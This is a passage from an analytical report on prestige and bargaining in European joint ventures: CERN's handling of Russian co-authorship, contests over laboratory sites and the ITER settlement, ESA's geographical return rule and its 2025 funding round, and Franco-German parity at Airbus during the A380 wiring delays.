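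The settlement separated the scientists' credit from their state's. A physicist in Moscow could still list the paper on a CV, and a ministry could use the certificate in its own accounts. But a certificate kept on file does not win a government admiration, and the published paper no longer showed that Russia had taken part.

*A Science4Peace initiative* (2024) calls the removal a discriminatory act based on country and points out that some collaborations outside CERN went on printing every affiliation. According to *Science4Peace in difficult times* (Van Mechelen, 2023), Belle II, an experiment in Japan, treated everyone alike by removing all affiliations and countries, and added a note that its acknowledgements did not endorse the statements of any government. Allen Caldwell, the spokesperson for a CERN experiment, told Research Professional News that many people doubted this would last,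 because institutions would insist on seeing their names (*A physics experiment in Japan is allowing Russian co-authorship*). If he was right, institutions value being listed even when they are one of hundreds.

Supporters of the sanctions replied that Russian institutes had publicly backed the war. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian member of ATLAS, also objected to the institutes' work on military projects. To people who held this view, listing an institute's address not only recorded its work but also presented it as a respectable partner, much as CERN membership had once done for West German physics.

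In June 2022 the CERN Council declared its intention to end cooperation with Russia and Belarus, and it confirmed the decision in December 2023. CERN had five-year agreements with both countries that would renew automatically unless one side gave notice. It let them expire, on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and on 30 November 2024 for Russia. Dubna had a separate agreement, which was still active when Russia's expired but allowed no new joint projects. Hryn'ova and others wanted to end that agreement too, since Russians make up 93 per cent of Dubna's staff. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia has kept its place in ITER, the fusion reactor that several powers are building in France. Russia is a full partner there by treaty, which makes it harder to remove. Its exclusion from CERN also differs from Britain's loss of access to EU programmes after Brexit, because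 Britain had chosen to leave the EU.

Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes the losses on both sides. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in funding for running costs, and equipment worth another 50 million. Russian contributions remained inside the detectors, including brass from more than a million Soviet naval shell casings in CMS. Scientists who returned to Russian institutes would stay listed as authors on the papers for a year, like anyone else who left.

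Alphabetical lists had prevented comparisons between countries, but Russia's claim to credit still depended on an address line that its partners controlled and could remove without disputing any of the work. About 90 of the scientists found posts at institutes in Europe or the United States and stayed at CERN. Any papers they sign in those posts count towards their new employers' countries.

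## Contests over where a shared laboratory stands

A physics paper can list institutions in forty countries, but the accelerator behind it has to stand in one place or straddle a border. Arguments over sites have delayed several joint laboratories by years, which suggests that membership alone does not satisfy governments. These arguments do not reflect a wish for prestige alone, because a host also expects building work, well-paid residents and orders for local firms. Hallonsten lists prestige alongside these benefits, though he notes that research on Grenoble has found no clear link between its joint laboratories and new industry nearby.

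### Geneva, 1952

When CERN's provisional council met in Amsterdam in October 1952, it had four proposed sites: Geneva, Copenhagen, Longjumeau near Paris, and the area around Arnhem, a Dutch city badly damaged in the war. Nikhef, the Dutch particle physics institute, describes the meeting, drawing on CERN's official history. After a day of presentations, the delegates agreed that all four sites met the technical requirements, so they had to choose on other grounds. Copenhagen was eliminated first. Delegates thought it cold, remote and too much the domain of the physicist Niels Bohr, and the British decided it was too close to Russia. France was eliminated next, mainly because many countries preferred a smaller and less dominant host.

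Renshon's idea of a status community helps explain that preference. Britain, France and West Germany compared themselves with one another, so a laboratory near Paris would have raised France above the other two, but none of them saw Switzerland as a competitor.

The Netherlands, like Switzerland, was a small country, and its candidate, Arnhem, had the support of Britain, West Germany and the northern countries. France and Italy backed Geneva. The Dutch delegate, Jan Bannier, recalled thirty years later that the French would have walked out if the fight had gone on for long, and that insisting on Arnhem might have endangered the whole project. The Netherlands withdrew, and the minutes record a unanimous decision. CERN's *Where to build?* attributes the choice to Geneva's central location, Swiss neutrality during the war and the international organisations already in the city. Geneva did have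 these advantages, but by Bannier's account the Dutch withdrew because they feared France would leave.

Denmark had asked for Copenhagen to become the centre for theory. In return for withdrawing, it hosted CERN's theorists there while builders prepared the Geneva site.

Some people in Geneva did not want to host CERN. According to SCNAT's *CERN and Switzerland*, the local Communist Party collected enough signatures to force a referendum on banning nuclear physics institutes from the canton. The party warned of risks to health and to Swiss neutrality, which had made Geneva acceptable to the other countries. In June 1953 voters rejected the ban by 16,539 to 7,332.

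### The second CERN laboratory

In the 1960s, European physicists wanted a proton accelerator with about ten times the energy of CERN's largest machine. Nearly everyone assumed it would need a new laboratory elsewhere, because planners thought the ground near Geneva too cramped for a ring 2.4 kilometres across and felt that another region should have a turn. *The difficult decision, taken in the 1960s* (Pestre, 1992) reports that CERN asked for sites in June 1964 and had 22 offers from nine states within a year. Pestre attributes this enthusiasm to national prestige and to a common belief that large research equipment brought contracts and new technology to its host.

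CERN's managers planned to settle the site last, so that no government could make its participation depend on winning. They also tried to make the choice a technical one. In 1967 three respected Council members from countries without a bid, chaired by Bannier, began to assess the sites. They scored each site on how easily CERN could build there, how well the laboratory would run, and how willing staff and their families would be to move. No site got the best mark on all three criteria, though the French and Italian sites each got it on two. The Greek site came last on all three.

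The Council thanked the panel and noted its report without discussion. Every government except France, whose site had ranked first, then sent in criticisms. Belgium objected that adding a score for rock hardness to a score for climate required a subjective judgement. It was right, because the ranking depended on the weight given to each factor, and engineers had no technical basis for deciding how much extra digging a better climate would justify.

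Two of the largest members then put the project in doubt. Hallonsten, drawing on later work by Pestre, writes that West Germany and Britain both threatened to withdraw unless they hosted the laboratory. Pestre's 1992 study, based on CERN's archives, supports this for West Germany but not for Britain. Pestre attributes Britain's refusal to join in June 1968 to its shortage of money and its reaction to France's veto on British entry to the Common Market. Britain had earlier complained about CERN's assessment of its site, so wounded pride may have contributed, but cost and politics are better documented as reasons.

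In December 1969 the West German government agreed to take part, but warned explicitly that the cabinet would reconsider if its own site, Drensteinfurt, was not chosen. Ministers from the six states willing to pay were due to choose a site at the end of January 1970. Days before the meeting, the German foreign minister asked for a postponement, and the Swiss organisers cancelled it. Pestre suspects that the Germans had realised Drensteinfurt would lose, though he could not consult the government files that would settle the point.

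In their book on the accelerator, Goldsmith and Shaw argue that West Germany, by then the largest contributor, would no longer accept worse treatment than Britain or France. Pestre broadly agrees, and notes that German delegates were also campaigning to make German the Council's third official language. An official language brings few jobs and no large contracts, so that campaign is clearer evidence that West Germany wanted status than the bid for the site is.

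Within a month, John Adams, who had built CERN's first large machine and now directed the new project, proposed putting the accelerator beside the existing laboratory instead. The plan soon placed it in a deep tunnel, with the old machine feeding it protons. In March 1970 he estimated that this would need an additional 750 million Swiss francs, against 1,431 million for a separate laboratory. Adams (1971) explains in *The European 300 GeV Programme* that the saving was possible only next to CERN, so the cheaper design also settled the site. The German government could tell its voters that Drensteinfurt had lost to a cheaper plan rather than to France or Italy.

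Physicists insisted on restoring the energy that Adams had cut to save money, so he enlarged the ring. Italy, Belgium and France regretted that the Council had dropped the earlier plan without debate. Britain joined in December 1970, and the following February all but two of the twelve members, Denmark and Greece, approved the project. Adams had removed cost as an obstacle as well as the site. Growth in national science budgets had fallen from around 15 per cent a year to a few per cent, so the lower cost would have attracted governments even if the site had not been in dispute. The outcome was not entirely neutral, since the new laboratory's buildings stood on the French side of the border. The accelerator later produced the W and Z particles.

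### Grenoble and Hamburg

The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility produces intense X-rays for studying materials and living tissue. Five countries proposed sites for it. France first offered Strasbourg, on the German border, and West Germany passively supported the bid. Officials in Grenoble then lobbied for their own city, with help from President Mitterrand, and France switched its bid. On 26 October 1984 the French and West German governments announced that they would build the facility at Grenoble, pay between 50 and 70 per cent of the construction costs, and invite other countries to join.

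The other governments had expected to take part in the decision. In May 1985 Physics Today reported that Italian and Danish participants felt their senior partners had ignored them. By then France and West Germany were offering to pay 68 per cent of the $220 million cost of construction and six years of operation, including 39 per cent from France. Italy countered by offering more than half the capital cost if the ring was built in Trieste, and Denmark offered 30 per cent for its own site at Risø. Observers suspected that West Germany had accepted Grenoble in return for French support for a wind tunnel in Cologne. Strasbourg got nothing comparable, and the French science minister did not mention synchrotrons in a speech at a symposium there, which scientists had planned to coincide with the start of construction.

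Italy and Denmark nevertheless signed the convention in December 1988, along with nine other states. The two large partners could impose the site because they were paying most of the costs, but they could not make other members contribute generously. Britain favoured Grenoble, but it had recently built a smaller X-ray source and offered only 7 per cent of the costs. Its partners pushed it up to 14 per cent, which they still considered too low. The facility's financial rules directed contracts towards members roughly in proportion to what they paid, so countries without the site got a share of the work.

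Germany ruled out a contest over the site of a later X-ray laboratory, the European XFEL, by announcing in 2003 that the machine would stand in Hamburg and that Germany would cover about half the construction cost. Project managers told Hallonsten that this made partners harder to recruit, because no other country had a chance of winning the site. When governments signed the convention in 2009, Germany held 53.6 per cent of the shares, Russia held 23.1 per cent, and none of the other ten countries held more than 4 per cent.

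### The price of ITER

The most explicit bargain over a site concerned ITER, the international fusion reactor. By December 2003 the talks were deadlocked between Cadarache in southern France and Rokkasho in northern Japan. SpaceWar reported that China and Russia supported the European site, while the United States and South Korea supported the Japanese one. In 2004 the EU signalled that it might go ahead without some of its partners.

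Japan and the EU broke the deadlock by agreeing what the loser would receive before they agreed who would lose. A government that might not get the site has a reason to make the loser's terms generous. Here the outcome was not wholly open. After officials settled the terms in May 2005, France's research minister suggested that Japan might decide not to host. A Japanese official replied that his side had never proposed anything that implied an intention to concede, according to CORDIS's *France and Japan disagree over outcome of ITER meeting*. Japan withdrew Rokkasho at a ministerial meeting in Moscow on 28 June.

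Japan and the European Union's *The roles of the Host and the non-Host for the ITER Project* (2005) sets out the terms. With six partners, they worked out as follows:

| | Europe (host) | Japan | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of construction cost | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of contracts for components | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of staff | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Payment towards fusion projects in Japan | €339 million | €339 million | None |

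Europe also promised to pay for preparing the site, support a Japanese candidate for Director-General, and hold many of the ITER Council's meetings in Japan. If countries later cooperated to build DEMO, a demonstration reactor to follow ITER, Europe would support Japan's bid to host it.

These terms show roughly how much a site is worth in other benefits. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Site agreed on for the ITER international fusion device* (2005) put the investment at €4.6 billion. Japan would pay a tenth of this, about €460 million, and its firms would supply components worth twice as much. The additional contracts and Europe's €339 million for projects in Japan came to about €800 million, as much as Japan had to pay into the reactor and those projects combined. The real benefit to Japan was smaller, because its firms had to do the work to earn the contracts and Europe could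 pay partly in equipment.

Japan lost the contest to host ITER but received 20 per cent of the contracts for 10 per cent of the cost, while Europe, the host, received 40 per cent for 50. A government that cared only about contracts for its money would have preferred to lose. In *Toward Construction of ITER* (2005), Yasuo Shimomura of the project's international team wrote that the loser would pay little and gain a great deal, and that he found it very hard, viewing the matter objectively, to understand why both sides insisted on hosting. One answer is prestige, and another is that the host's engineers would gain experience in running the machine and its region would have decades of work.

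Europe also gave up some control. Its initial share of the cost fell to five-elevenths when India joined in December 2005. The EU takes part through Euratom, its atomic energy community. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) describes voting rules that give Euratom three votes during construction and each of the six other members one. Six votes are enough to pass an ordinary decision, so the other members can outvote the host if they all agree, except on matters such as compliance with French safety law.

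Some of Japan's gains lasted better than others. In November 2005 the partners agreed to appoint Kaname Ikeda, a nuclear engineer who was Japan's ambassador to Croatia, as Director-General. The post later passed to others, and Pietro Barabaschi, an Italian, has held it since 2022. Japan has recently fallen far short of filling its staff allocation. The ITER Organization's *2025 Report on Human Resources* (2026) counts 58 Japanese among 1,092 employees, or 5.3 per cent. China and Russia, which had no special allocation, each had at least 100.

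The projects in Japan were more durable. The *Agreement between the Government of Japan and the European Atomic Energy Community* provides for a smaller fusion machine, a research centre, and design work on a facility for testing reactor materials. Japan hosts the secretariat, and the two sides decide by consensus. Rokkasho, which lost the bid to host the reactor, now has a fusion institute.

### What made losing acceptable

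Membership was enough to keep most losing bidders in these projects, but they still fought to host them. CERN's success probably made the fights worse. In 1952 only four governments offered a site for the untested laboratory, and twelve years later nine wanted to host its successor. If a joint body's reputation makes its site more attractive, pooled prestige increases the value of hosting, which is the one benefit members cannot share.

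Neutral ground worked when the large states preferred a small host to a victory for one another. A neutral site is harder to find if the project needs resources that only a large state can provide. Using an existing site avoids choosing a new winner, but it favours the country that already hosts. CERN stayed on the edge of Geneva when it built the 27-kilometre tunnel that now houses the Large Hadron Collider. Governments choosing a joint laboratory's first site may therefore also be choosing the site of its later machines, which gives them more reason to compete at the start.

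Compensation works best when the country that loses the site can use it whatever the other members do later. Japan could start work on its three fusion projects while ITER was under construction, but Europe's promise to support Japan as host of DEMO has value only if governments decide to build that reactor together.

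## How ESA returns contracts to the states that pay

Japan gave up the ITER site in return for benefits that included a double share of the contracts. ESA promises contracts to every member, whether or not it hosts anything. Under its rule of geographical return, ESA awards contracts to member states roughly in proportion to what they pay. The rule governs workshare, which is one country's part of a joint project's design, production or contracts. In the 1960s ELDO, the organisation formed to build a European launcher, divided workshare more crudely, by giving each large member a piece of the rocket to build.

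### One stage each

Britain supplied its cancelled missile, Blue Streak, as the first stage of ELDO's rocket, Europa. France built the second stage and West Germany the third. Italy made the test satellites, Belgium and the Netherlands provided ground equipment, and Australia lent its launch range at Woomera. Each government placed the contracts for its own piece, so ELDO's staff had little authority over the firms whose work had to fit together.

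Britain's Blue Streak stage flew well from its first test in 1964, but no launch put a satellite into orbit. The French stage failed twice in 1967, and the German stage failed in 1968 and 1969. In June 1970 all three stages fired, but the cover over the satellite did not come off, which left the rocket too heavy to reach orbit. A later version broke up over the Atlantic in November 1971, and governments cancelled the programme in 1973. Because each country built its own stage, it was easy to see whose part had failed. Britain could point out that Blue Streak had worked, but this did not improve the joint rocket's reputation.

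ESA replaced ELDO and its scientific counterpart, ESRO, in 1975. ESA's *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (2005) lets the Director General award most contracts directly, and the agency owns what it pays for. A state is entitled to a share of the work as a whole, but not to a particular stage. Once a phase of a programme is under way, a participant may withdraw only if costs overrun by more than 20 per cent, which restricts the kind of threat to withdraw that Britain had made almost every year at ELDO.

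ESA's first rocket, Ariane, had a clear leader. France paid more than 60 per cent of the development cost, and its space agency managed the work. Ariane reached orbit on its first flight, in December 1979. The new arrangement may not explain that success, since French engineers had also learned from Europa's failures.

### Compulsory and optional payments

Every ESA member contributes to mandatory activities such as the science programme. The Council sets the budget for these activities by unanimous vote, for five years at a time. Each state's share depends on its average national income over the latest three years with available figures, and no state has to pay more than 25 per cent. In Bremen in November 2025, members agreed to raise science spending by 3.5 per cent a year above inflation.

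A majority of all member states must vote for an optional programme, and those that do not want to take part then have three months to opt out. Participants again share the cost by national income unless they agree on another division, and in practice they pay according to their interest in the programme. States outside a programme cannot vote on matters that concern only that programme.

### The return coefficient

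ESA measures geographical return with a ratio:

return coefficient = a state's share of the weighted value of all contracts ÷ its share of all contributions

ESA weights contracts by their technological interest, so a euro of advanced design can count for more than a euro of routine construction. The target return coefficient for every state is 1.

Suppose three states pay ESA €1 billion. ESA spends €100 million on its own costs and €900 million on contracts. Suppose also that design work counts in full and construction at half its value. States A and B receive only design work, while State C receives €60 million of design and €120 million of construction.

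| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | €500m (50%) | €300m (30%) | €200m (20%) |
| Contracts | €450m | €270m | €180m |
| Weighted value | €450m | €270m | €120m |
| Share of weighted value | 53.6% | 32.1% | 14.3% |
| Return coefficient | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.71 |

All three states got back 90 cents for each euro they paid, but C's coefficient is far below the others because most of its work was routine. If ESA gave the next €60 million of design work to C, and contributions stayed in the same proportions, all three coefficients would equal 1.

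The Council sets a floor for the coefficient, and the convention requires that floor to be at least 0.8. ESA calculates the figures every quarter and reviews them formally every five years, with an interim review before the end of the third year. If a state's coefficient seems likely to fall below the floor, the Director General must propose a remedy to the Council, and correcting the shortfall takes precedence over the normal rules for awarding contracts.

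ESA also computes returns for each programme separately. According to ESA, its invitations to tender often restrict bidding to firms from particular countries. It audits companies to check their nationality, looking at where they have their registered office, make decisions and do research, and where the work will take place. Otherwise a large firm could open a small office in a country that was owed contracts and do the work elsewhere.

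European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* reports that ESA in practice achieves a ratio of 0.9 to 0.95 for all member states over five years. That range makes sense only as a minimum, because the states' shares of contracts and of contributions each add up to 100 per cent. If one state's coefficient is below 1, another's must be above 1. The coefficient is therefore a positional good, even though all members can receive more contracts when the budget grows.

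### Buying the lead in a field

Optional programmes let a government concentrate its money where it wants to lead. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), the final record of the pledges at Bremen, allows a comparison of the two largest contributors in four fields:

| Programme | Largest contributor | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
| Support for Ariane 6, the heavy rocket | France, 53% | Germany, 16% |
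| Support for Vega C, a smaller rocket | Italy, 50% | France, 25% |
| Satellites for 5G and 6G telecommunications | Britain, 43% | Germany, 18% |
| Exploration, including the space station | Germany, 30% | Italy, 28% |

Germany has long led Europe's work on the space station. It paid about two-fifths of Europe's share, engineers in Bremen assembled the European laboratory, Columbus, and controllers near Munich run it. Italy now pays almost as much as Germany for exploration, so Germany's lead is much narrower than France's lead in Ariane 6.

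A large payer also gains formal power. To start a new phase of an optional programme, ESA needs the votes of two-thirds of the participating states, and those states must provide at least two-thirds of the money. Any state that pays more than a third can therefore block the decision, as France could for Ariane 6, although the others may then arrange to continue without it. In CERN's Council, by contrast, Germany and Estonia have one vote each, however much they pay.

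Leadership gained in this way is not secure, because another state can outbid the leader. Germany has pledged 55 per cent of the money for a programme on future launch technology, and France 1 per cent. A leader can also lose interest. Britain led TRUTHS, a planned satellite for making climate measurements more accurate, but at Bremen it moved about €78 million out of the project, and the Czech Republic and Greece moved their much smaller sums too. RAND's *Monitoring, Evaluation and Benefits Management for the UK’s investments* advises the UK Space Agency to do more to draw other members into missions that match British priorities.

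### What the rule costs

Critics of geographical return say it makes programmes slower and more expensive. A main contractor may have to pass over the best supplier because that supplier is in the wrong country, or divide a job among more firms than necessary. Advanced Television (2024) reports that people often blame the rule for manufacturing delays. In his report for the EU on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called the rule a major obstacle to keeping up with the launch industry.

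These criticisms do not include an estimate of what the rule costs, which would be difficult to calculate. Nobody knows what Ariane 6 would have cost if its managers had been free to choose any supplier. Comparing its cost with that of SpaceX's rockets would not isolate the effect of the rule, because SpaceX also reuses its boosters and launches far more often.

The main argument for the rule is that governments would pay less without it. Josef Aschbacher, ESA's Director General, said after a Council meeting in December 2024 that member states had confirmed the rule's importance. If the rule raised costs by 15 per cent, ESA could buy only 87 per cent as much with the same budget, so abolishing it would be worthwhile only if contributions fell by less than 13 per cent.

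The EU is a partial counterexample, because it pays for the Galileo navigation satellites without guaranteeing each country a proportional share of the contracts. But that money comes from the EU's general budget, whereas governments decide how much to put into each of ESA's optional programmes and can easily compare what they pay with the contracts they get back.

The French research minister, Philippe Baptiste, told the Bremen conference that Europe had to give up its "pipe dreams, starting with geographic return". Alta Grove's *Launchers, secure comms, LEO PNT* reports that no other ESA government shares the French position. France has strong space companies that could expect to do well in open competition, so it needs a guarantee less than most members do.

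### An experiment with rockets

In December 2024 a group drawn from industry, governments and ESA's management recommended keeping geographical return but simplifying it, with fewer separate accounts and more flexible programmes. ESA also planned to let contractors choose their partners and then to adjust governments' contributions to match where the work went. The journalist de Selding reported in late 2024, in *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules*, that some people in industry doubted whether governments would accept this.

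The trial was the European Launcher Challenge, which supports new commercial rockets. ESA's director of space transportation said there would be no constraints on geographical return. Governments pledged €902 million, about twice what ESA had expected, but nearly four-fifths of that was money France, Germany and Spain pledged to their own companies. France put its entire €179 million into MaiaSpace, and Spain put all of its €169 million into PLD Space. About 98 per cent of Germany's €363 million went to Isar Aerospace and Rocket Factory Augsburg.

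Governments therefore still preferred to spend at home after the formal rule was removed. Those that could choose a domestic company did not need a formula to bring the money home. Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden had no company in the contest and pledged nothing. Norway was a partial exception. It pledged €30 million, mostly for Isar's rocket, but that rocket launches from a Norwegian spaceport. This suggests that geographical return matters most to junior partners, which have few national champions to fund and would find it harder to win work without a guarantee.

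Wider reform was still unfinished after Bremen. Aschbacher (2025) wrote in *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting* that ESA would update its procurement rules and its framework for geographical return. A planned merger of the satellite businesses of Airbus, Thales and Leonardo may complicate the reform, because it would leave fewer independent companies to compete for contracts. Aschbacher has said ESA will take the merger into account in its industrial policy (Agence Europe, *According to Josef Aschbacher, merger of satellite divisions*).

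### The 2025 subscriptions

ESA's governments set most of its funding every three years at a ministerial council. At the 2025 council in Bremen, the five largest contributors pledged more than 70 per cent of the money. The figures below come mainly from Payload's *ESA Secures Record Funding Levels at 2025 Council of Ministers* (2025) and European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* (2025).

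| State | 2022 (€bn) | 2025 (€bn) | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3.5 | 5.1 | 23% |
| France | 3.2 | 3.6 | 17% |
| Italy | 3.1 | 3.5 | 16% |
| Spain | 0.9 | 1.9 | 8% |
| Britain | 1.9 | 1.7 | 8% |

Belgium came next with about 5 per cent. Canada, which takes part under a cooperation agreement, pledged €408 million, and Portugal pledged €205 million. Sweden and Romania, like Britain, reduced their contributions. The German government announced a larger figure of €5.4 billion because it used current prices, as DLR's *Germany invests 5.4 billion euros in the future of European space* (2025) explains.

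The total rose from €22.1 billion at the end of the meeting to €22.3 billion in the final count a few days later. ESA kept some subscriptions open into 2026 so that governments could join its new security programme. No new funding round has followed. Ministers are due to meet in Rome on 15 December 2026 to discuss exploration, but ESA (2026) expects any early work to fit within existing budgets. Ministers will make the main financial decisions at the next full ministerial council, in 2028.

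### Contracts and prestige

Governments mostly defend their payments to ESA by citing economic benefits. The British government's *UK space sector factsheet* (2025) claims a direct return of £7.49 for every £1 invested, and attributes 150 jobs in Britain to building Vigil, a satellite that will monitor space weather. The return coefficient only partly fits this reasoning. The formula gives extra weight to advanced technology, whereas governments that wanted only employment could count jobs or wages. It therefore also serves governments that want their industry to acquire difficult skills.

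Most of these contracts bring little prestige. A firm may employ many people to make valves for Ariane 6, but few outsiders will admire its country for that. Leading a whole programme brings more prestige, because the public can associate a rocket with France or Italy. For example, Spain's science minister, Diana Morant, said that PLD Space's Miura 5 rocket would soon place Spain "among the 10 countries with their own capacity for access to space".

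Spain already had access to space through Ariane 6 and Vega C, which it helps to pay for. Morant was claiming that Spain belonged to a smaller group of states with their own rockets. Spain also expected Miura 5 to bring jobs and greater security, so prestige may not have been the main reason for funding it. But her claim would make little sense if a share in Europe's joint rockets had given Spain all the status it wanted.

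The pledges also suggest that governments prefer to fund programmes that support their own companies. Exploration includes some of ESA's most celebrated work, such as human spaceflight and a planned Mars rover, but it received 21 per cent less than ESA had requested. The launcher challenge, in which governments could back a national company by name, received far more than expected. Concern about relying on foreign rockets may explain much of the difference, but it would not by itself require France, Germany and Spain to support separate rockets.

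A state can gain rank simply by contributing more, as Gilady's account of expensive display would predict. Germany's space minister, Dorothee Bär, said at Bremen that her country had to take a leading role within Europe, and mentioned that it was the EU's largest. ESA promised its three seats on American lunar missions to astronauts from the three biggest contributors, with a German going first. Spain doubled its contribution and overtook Britain, and the following July the head of its delegation became chair of ESA's Council. Britain cut its contribution by only 9 per cent in cash terms but fell from fourth place to fifth. European Spaceflight named it among the meeting's biggest losers, in a year when ESA raised more money than ever before.

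## How France and Germany divided posts and factories in Airbus

ESA gives each state work roughly in proportion to what it pays. In Airbus, France and Germany insisted on parity, an agreed balance of posts, shares and work in which neither country dominated. Parity mattered more than it would have in a shared laboratory because both countries were merging their main aircraft makers into the joint firm. CERN's members kept their own accelerators, so Airbus is the closest precedent among the European bodies for a state asked to give up a national programme.

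### Sections by country

The consortium of 1970 divided each aircraft by country, much as ELDO had divided its rocket. *La situation d'EADS et ses perspectives d'évolution*, a report to the French Senate by Le Grand and Ries (2007), lists the parts: Aérospatiale built the cockpit and central section, the German partner the fuselage, British Aerospace the wings and Spain's CASA the tail. Each firm charged the consortium for its sections, and workers in Toulouse assembled the aircraft. This arrangement worked far better for Airbus than it had for ELDO. Airbus's share of the world's annual airliner deliveries rose from 15 per cent in 1990 to 52 per cent in 2006.

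The British company Hawker Siddeley made Airbus's wings even before Britain was a partner. Lynch and Johnman (2006) point out that people have judged Britain's 1969 withdrawal harshly in light of Airbus's later success. *Perfidious Albion?*, an article on the same decision, attributes it to severe financial constraint and rejects the idea that it was irrational or anti-European. Hawker Siddeley's wing business gave Britain a way back. When British Aerospace joined in 1979, France and Germany gave up equal amounts to make room, which left each with 37.9 per cent. In October 2006 the British company, by then called BAE Systems, sold its stake for €2.75 billion. Britain no longer owned a share, but Airbus still employed about 9,500 people at its two British plants.

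Final assembly was harder to divide, because a finished airliner has to leave from one city. Toulouse assembled every Airbus until the early 1990s, when Hamburg began to assemble the A321. Both cities then wanted to build the A380, a double-deck airliner Airbus launched in 2000, and the partners split the work. The Los Angeles Times' *Woes May Have Airbus in a Stall* reported in 2006 that Hamburg shipped fuselage sections to Toulouse for assembly, and that the aircraft then flew to Hamburg for paint, seats and cabin before returning to Toulouse for the customer to collect.

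Both countries also spent public money on the project. According to The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006), Hamburg filled in acres of the River Elbe so the plant could expand, and French taxpayers paid to widen the roads and bridges on the way to Toulouse.

Jobs on the assembly line explain only part of this rivalry. Airbus, which then employed nearly 57,000 people, expected the line for its next large airliner, the A350, to employ about 1,800. A host could also hope that suppliers would settle nearby, and an assembly line is the part of the business that the public sees.

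### Two chairmen and two chief executives

In July 2000 France's Aérospatiale Matra, Germany's Dasa and Spain's CASA merged to form the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS), which owned 80 per cent of Airbus. France could have claimed a larger share than Germany because the French company's sales in the previous year were €12.3 billion, against €9.2 billion for the German one, but the two sides took equal stakes. The French state and the media group Lagardère held the French stake together, while the carmaker DaimlerChrysler held the German one. The German state owned no shares and relied on DaimlerChrysler to protect its interests.

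The French state owned 15 per cent of EADS but also accepted having no direct representative on the board, because DaimlerChrysler opposed giving it any right to intervene. Le Grand and Ries report that DaimlerChrysler might otherwise have joined forces with BAE and left France out. They conclude that German support depended on strict equality of power, and that EADS would probably not exist if France had refused.

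The founders also applied this equality to the voting rules. By 2007 the board had eleven members, five from each side and one Spaniard. Decisions needed seven votes, so even with the Spaniard's support, either side would be one vote short.

EADS had two chairmen and two chief executives, one French and one German in each pair. Below them, French and German managers tended to report to someone of the other nationality, according to a tenth-anniversary article in FlightGlobal. In July 2006, for example, the Frenchman Christian Streiff became head of Airbus and reported to the German co-chief executive, Tom Enders. DW noted that Streiff's predecessor, the German Gustav Humbert, had reported to the French co-chief executive.

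Under these rules, a vacancy in one post could hold up decisions about others. In mid-2005, FlightGlobal reported, Noël Forgeard was still running Airbus even though the shareholders had already chosen him as co-chief executive of EADS, because they were still arguing over who should run the main businesses. The following year, according to Aviation Strategy's *Airbus*, EADS delayed announcing Fabrice Brégier as Airbus's chief operating officer until it could find a senior German to balance him. Managers in each country also asked their politicians for help in competing for work and money.

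### The A380's wiring

Each A380 needed about 530 kilometres of wiring, with 100,000 wires and 40,300 connectors. Hamburg installed the wiring in its fuselage sections before Toulouse joined them to the rest, so engineers in both cities had to work from the same up-to-date model of the aircraft. While he was head of Airbus, Forgeard had asked all the countries to adopt one design system, Catia 5, but Hamburg kept using older software.

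The design changed often, and the Hamburg teams could not revise their three-dimensional model quickly enough. According to Forgeard, they also failed to check that their drawings still matched the overall design. Nobody in Hamburg detected the mistake, and workers found that the wires did not fit only when the sections reached Toulouse. The wires were five centimetres too short, according to a 2008 US embassy cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate*.

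Airbus took some aircraft apart and had to rewire the first 26 by hand. Streiff said installing the wiring was taking nearly six months per aircraft instead of two (Los Angeles Times' *Airbus Hit Hard by A380 Setback*). The division of work by country also complicated the repair. According to the embassy cable, Airbus sent 1,300 German mechanics to Toulouse because that part of the aircraft was Germany's responsibility and local French workers could not take it over.

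EADS revised its delivery plan three times:

| Planned A380 deliveries | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 20 | 28 | 32 | 29 | 109 |
| June 2005 | 2 | 29 | 39 | 45 | 115 |
| June 2006 | 0 | 13 | 27 | 43 | 83 |
| October 2006 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 25 | 39 |

Airbus admitted in October 2006 that the June revision had been too optimistic because managers had underestimated the remaining work (domain-b's *Airbus confirms further A380 delay and launches company restructuring plan* (2006)). EADS shares had fallen by 26 per cent on 14 June. Airbus delivered a record 434 aircraft in 2006 but made an operating loss of €572 million, after a profit of €2.3 billion the year before. Le Grand and Ries put the cash cost of the A380's problems at €6.5 billion. AviationPros' *A380's Wiring Fix for Just One Plane, Not Whole Fleet* estimated the lost profit at about €5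 billion. A falling dollar also hurt Airbus, which sold its aircraft in dollars but paid half its costs in euros. Every ten-cent fall in the dollar reduced its revenue by €1.2 billion.

Forgeard and Humbert resigned in July 2006. The French market regulator was already investigating sales of EADS shares before the June announcement, according to a report by the Assemblée nationale. The regulator cleared the executives in 2009. Streiff, who replaced Humbert, blamed the incomplete integration of the four national businesses. He resigned after three months, and EADS put Louis Gallois, its new French co-chief executive, in charge of Airbus as well (Airbus (2006)).

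People who explained the crisis often had their own conduct to defend. Forgeard told the Senate's inquiry that operational errors in Hamburg had caused the wiring problems. Arnaud Lagardère, who co-chaired the board, told the inquiry that Forgeard had neglected the A380 while lobbying French ministries for the job of Philippe Camus, then the French co-chief executive. Le Grand and Ries accepted that this feud between two Frenchmen had done much to cause the delay. They also blamed the complexity of the aircraft, national rivalries within the company and the double command at every level. Parity may have made the feud worse, since it reserved one of the two top jobs for a Frenchman and gave Paris a say in who got it.

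### How Airbus divided the job cuts

In February 2007 Gallois presented Power8, a recovery plan meant to save €2.1 billion a year from 2010. It would cut 10,000 jobs over four years without compulsory redundancies. About half were Airbus's own jobs, and temporary workers and subcontractors' staff held the rest. DW's *EADS Streamlined* (2007) reported that France and Germany each tried to limit the cuts on its own territory.

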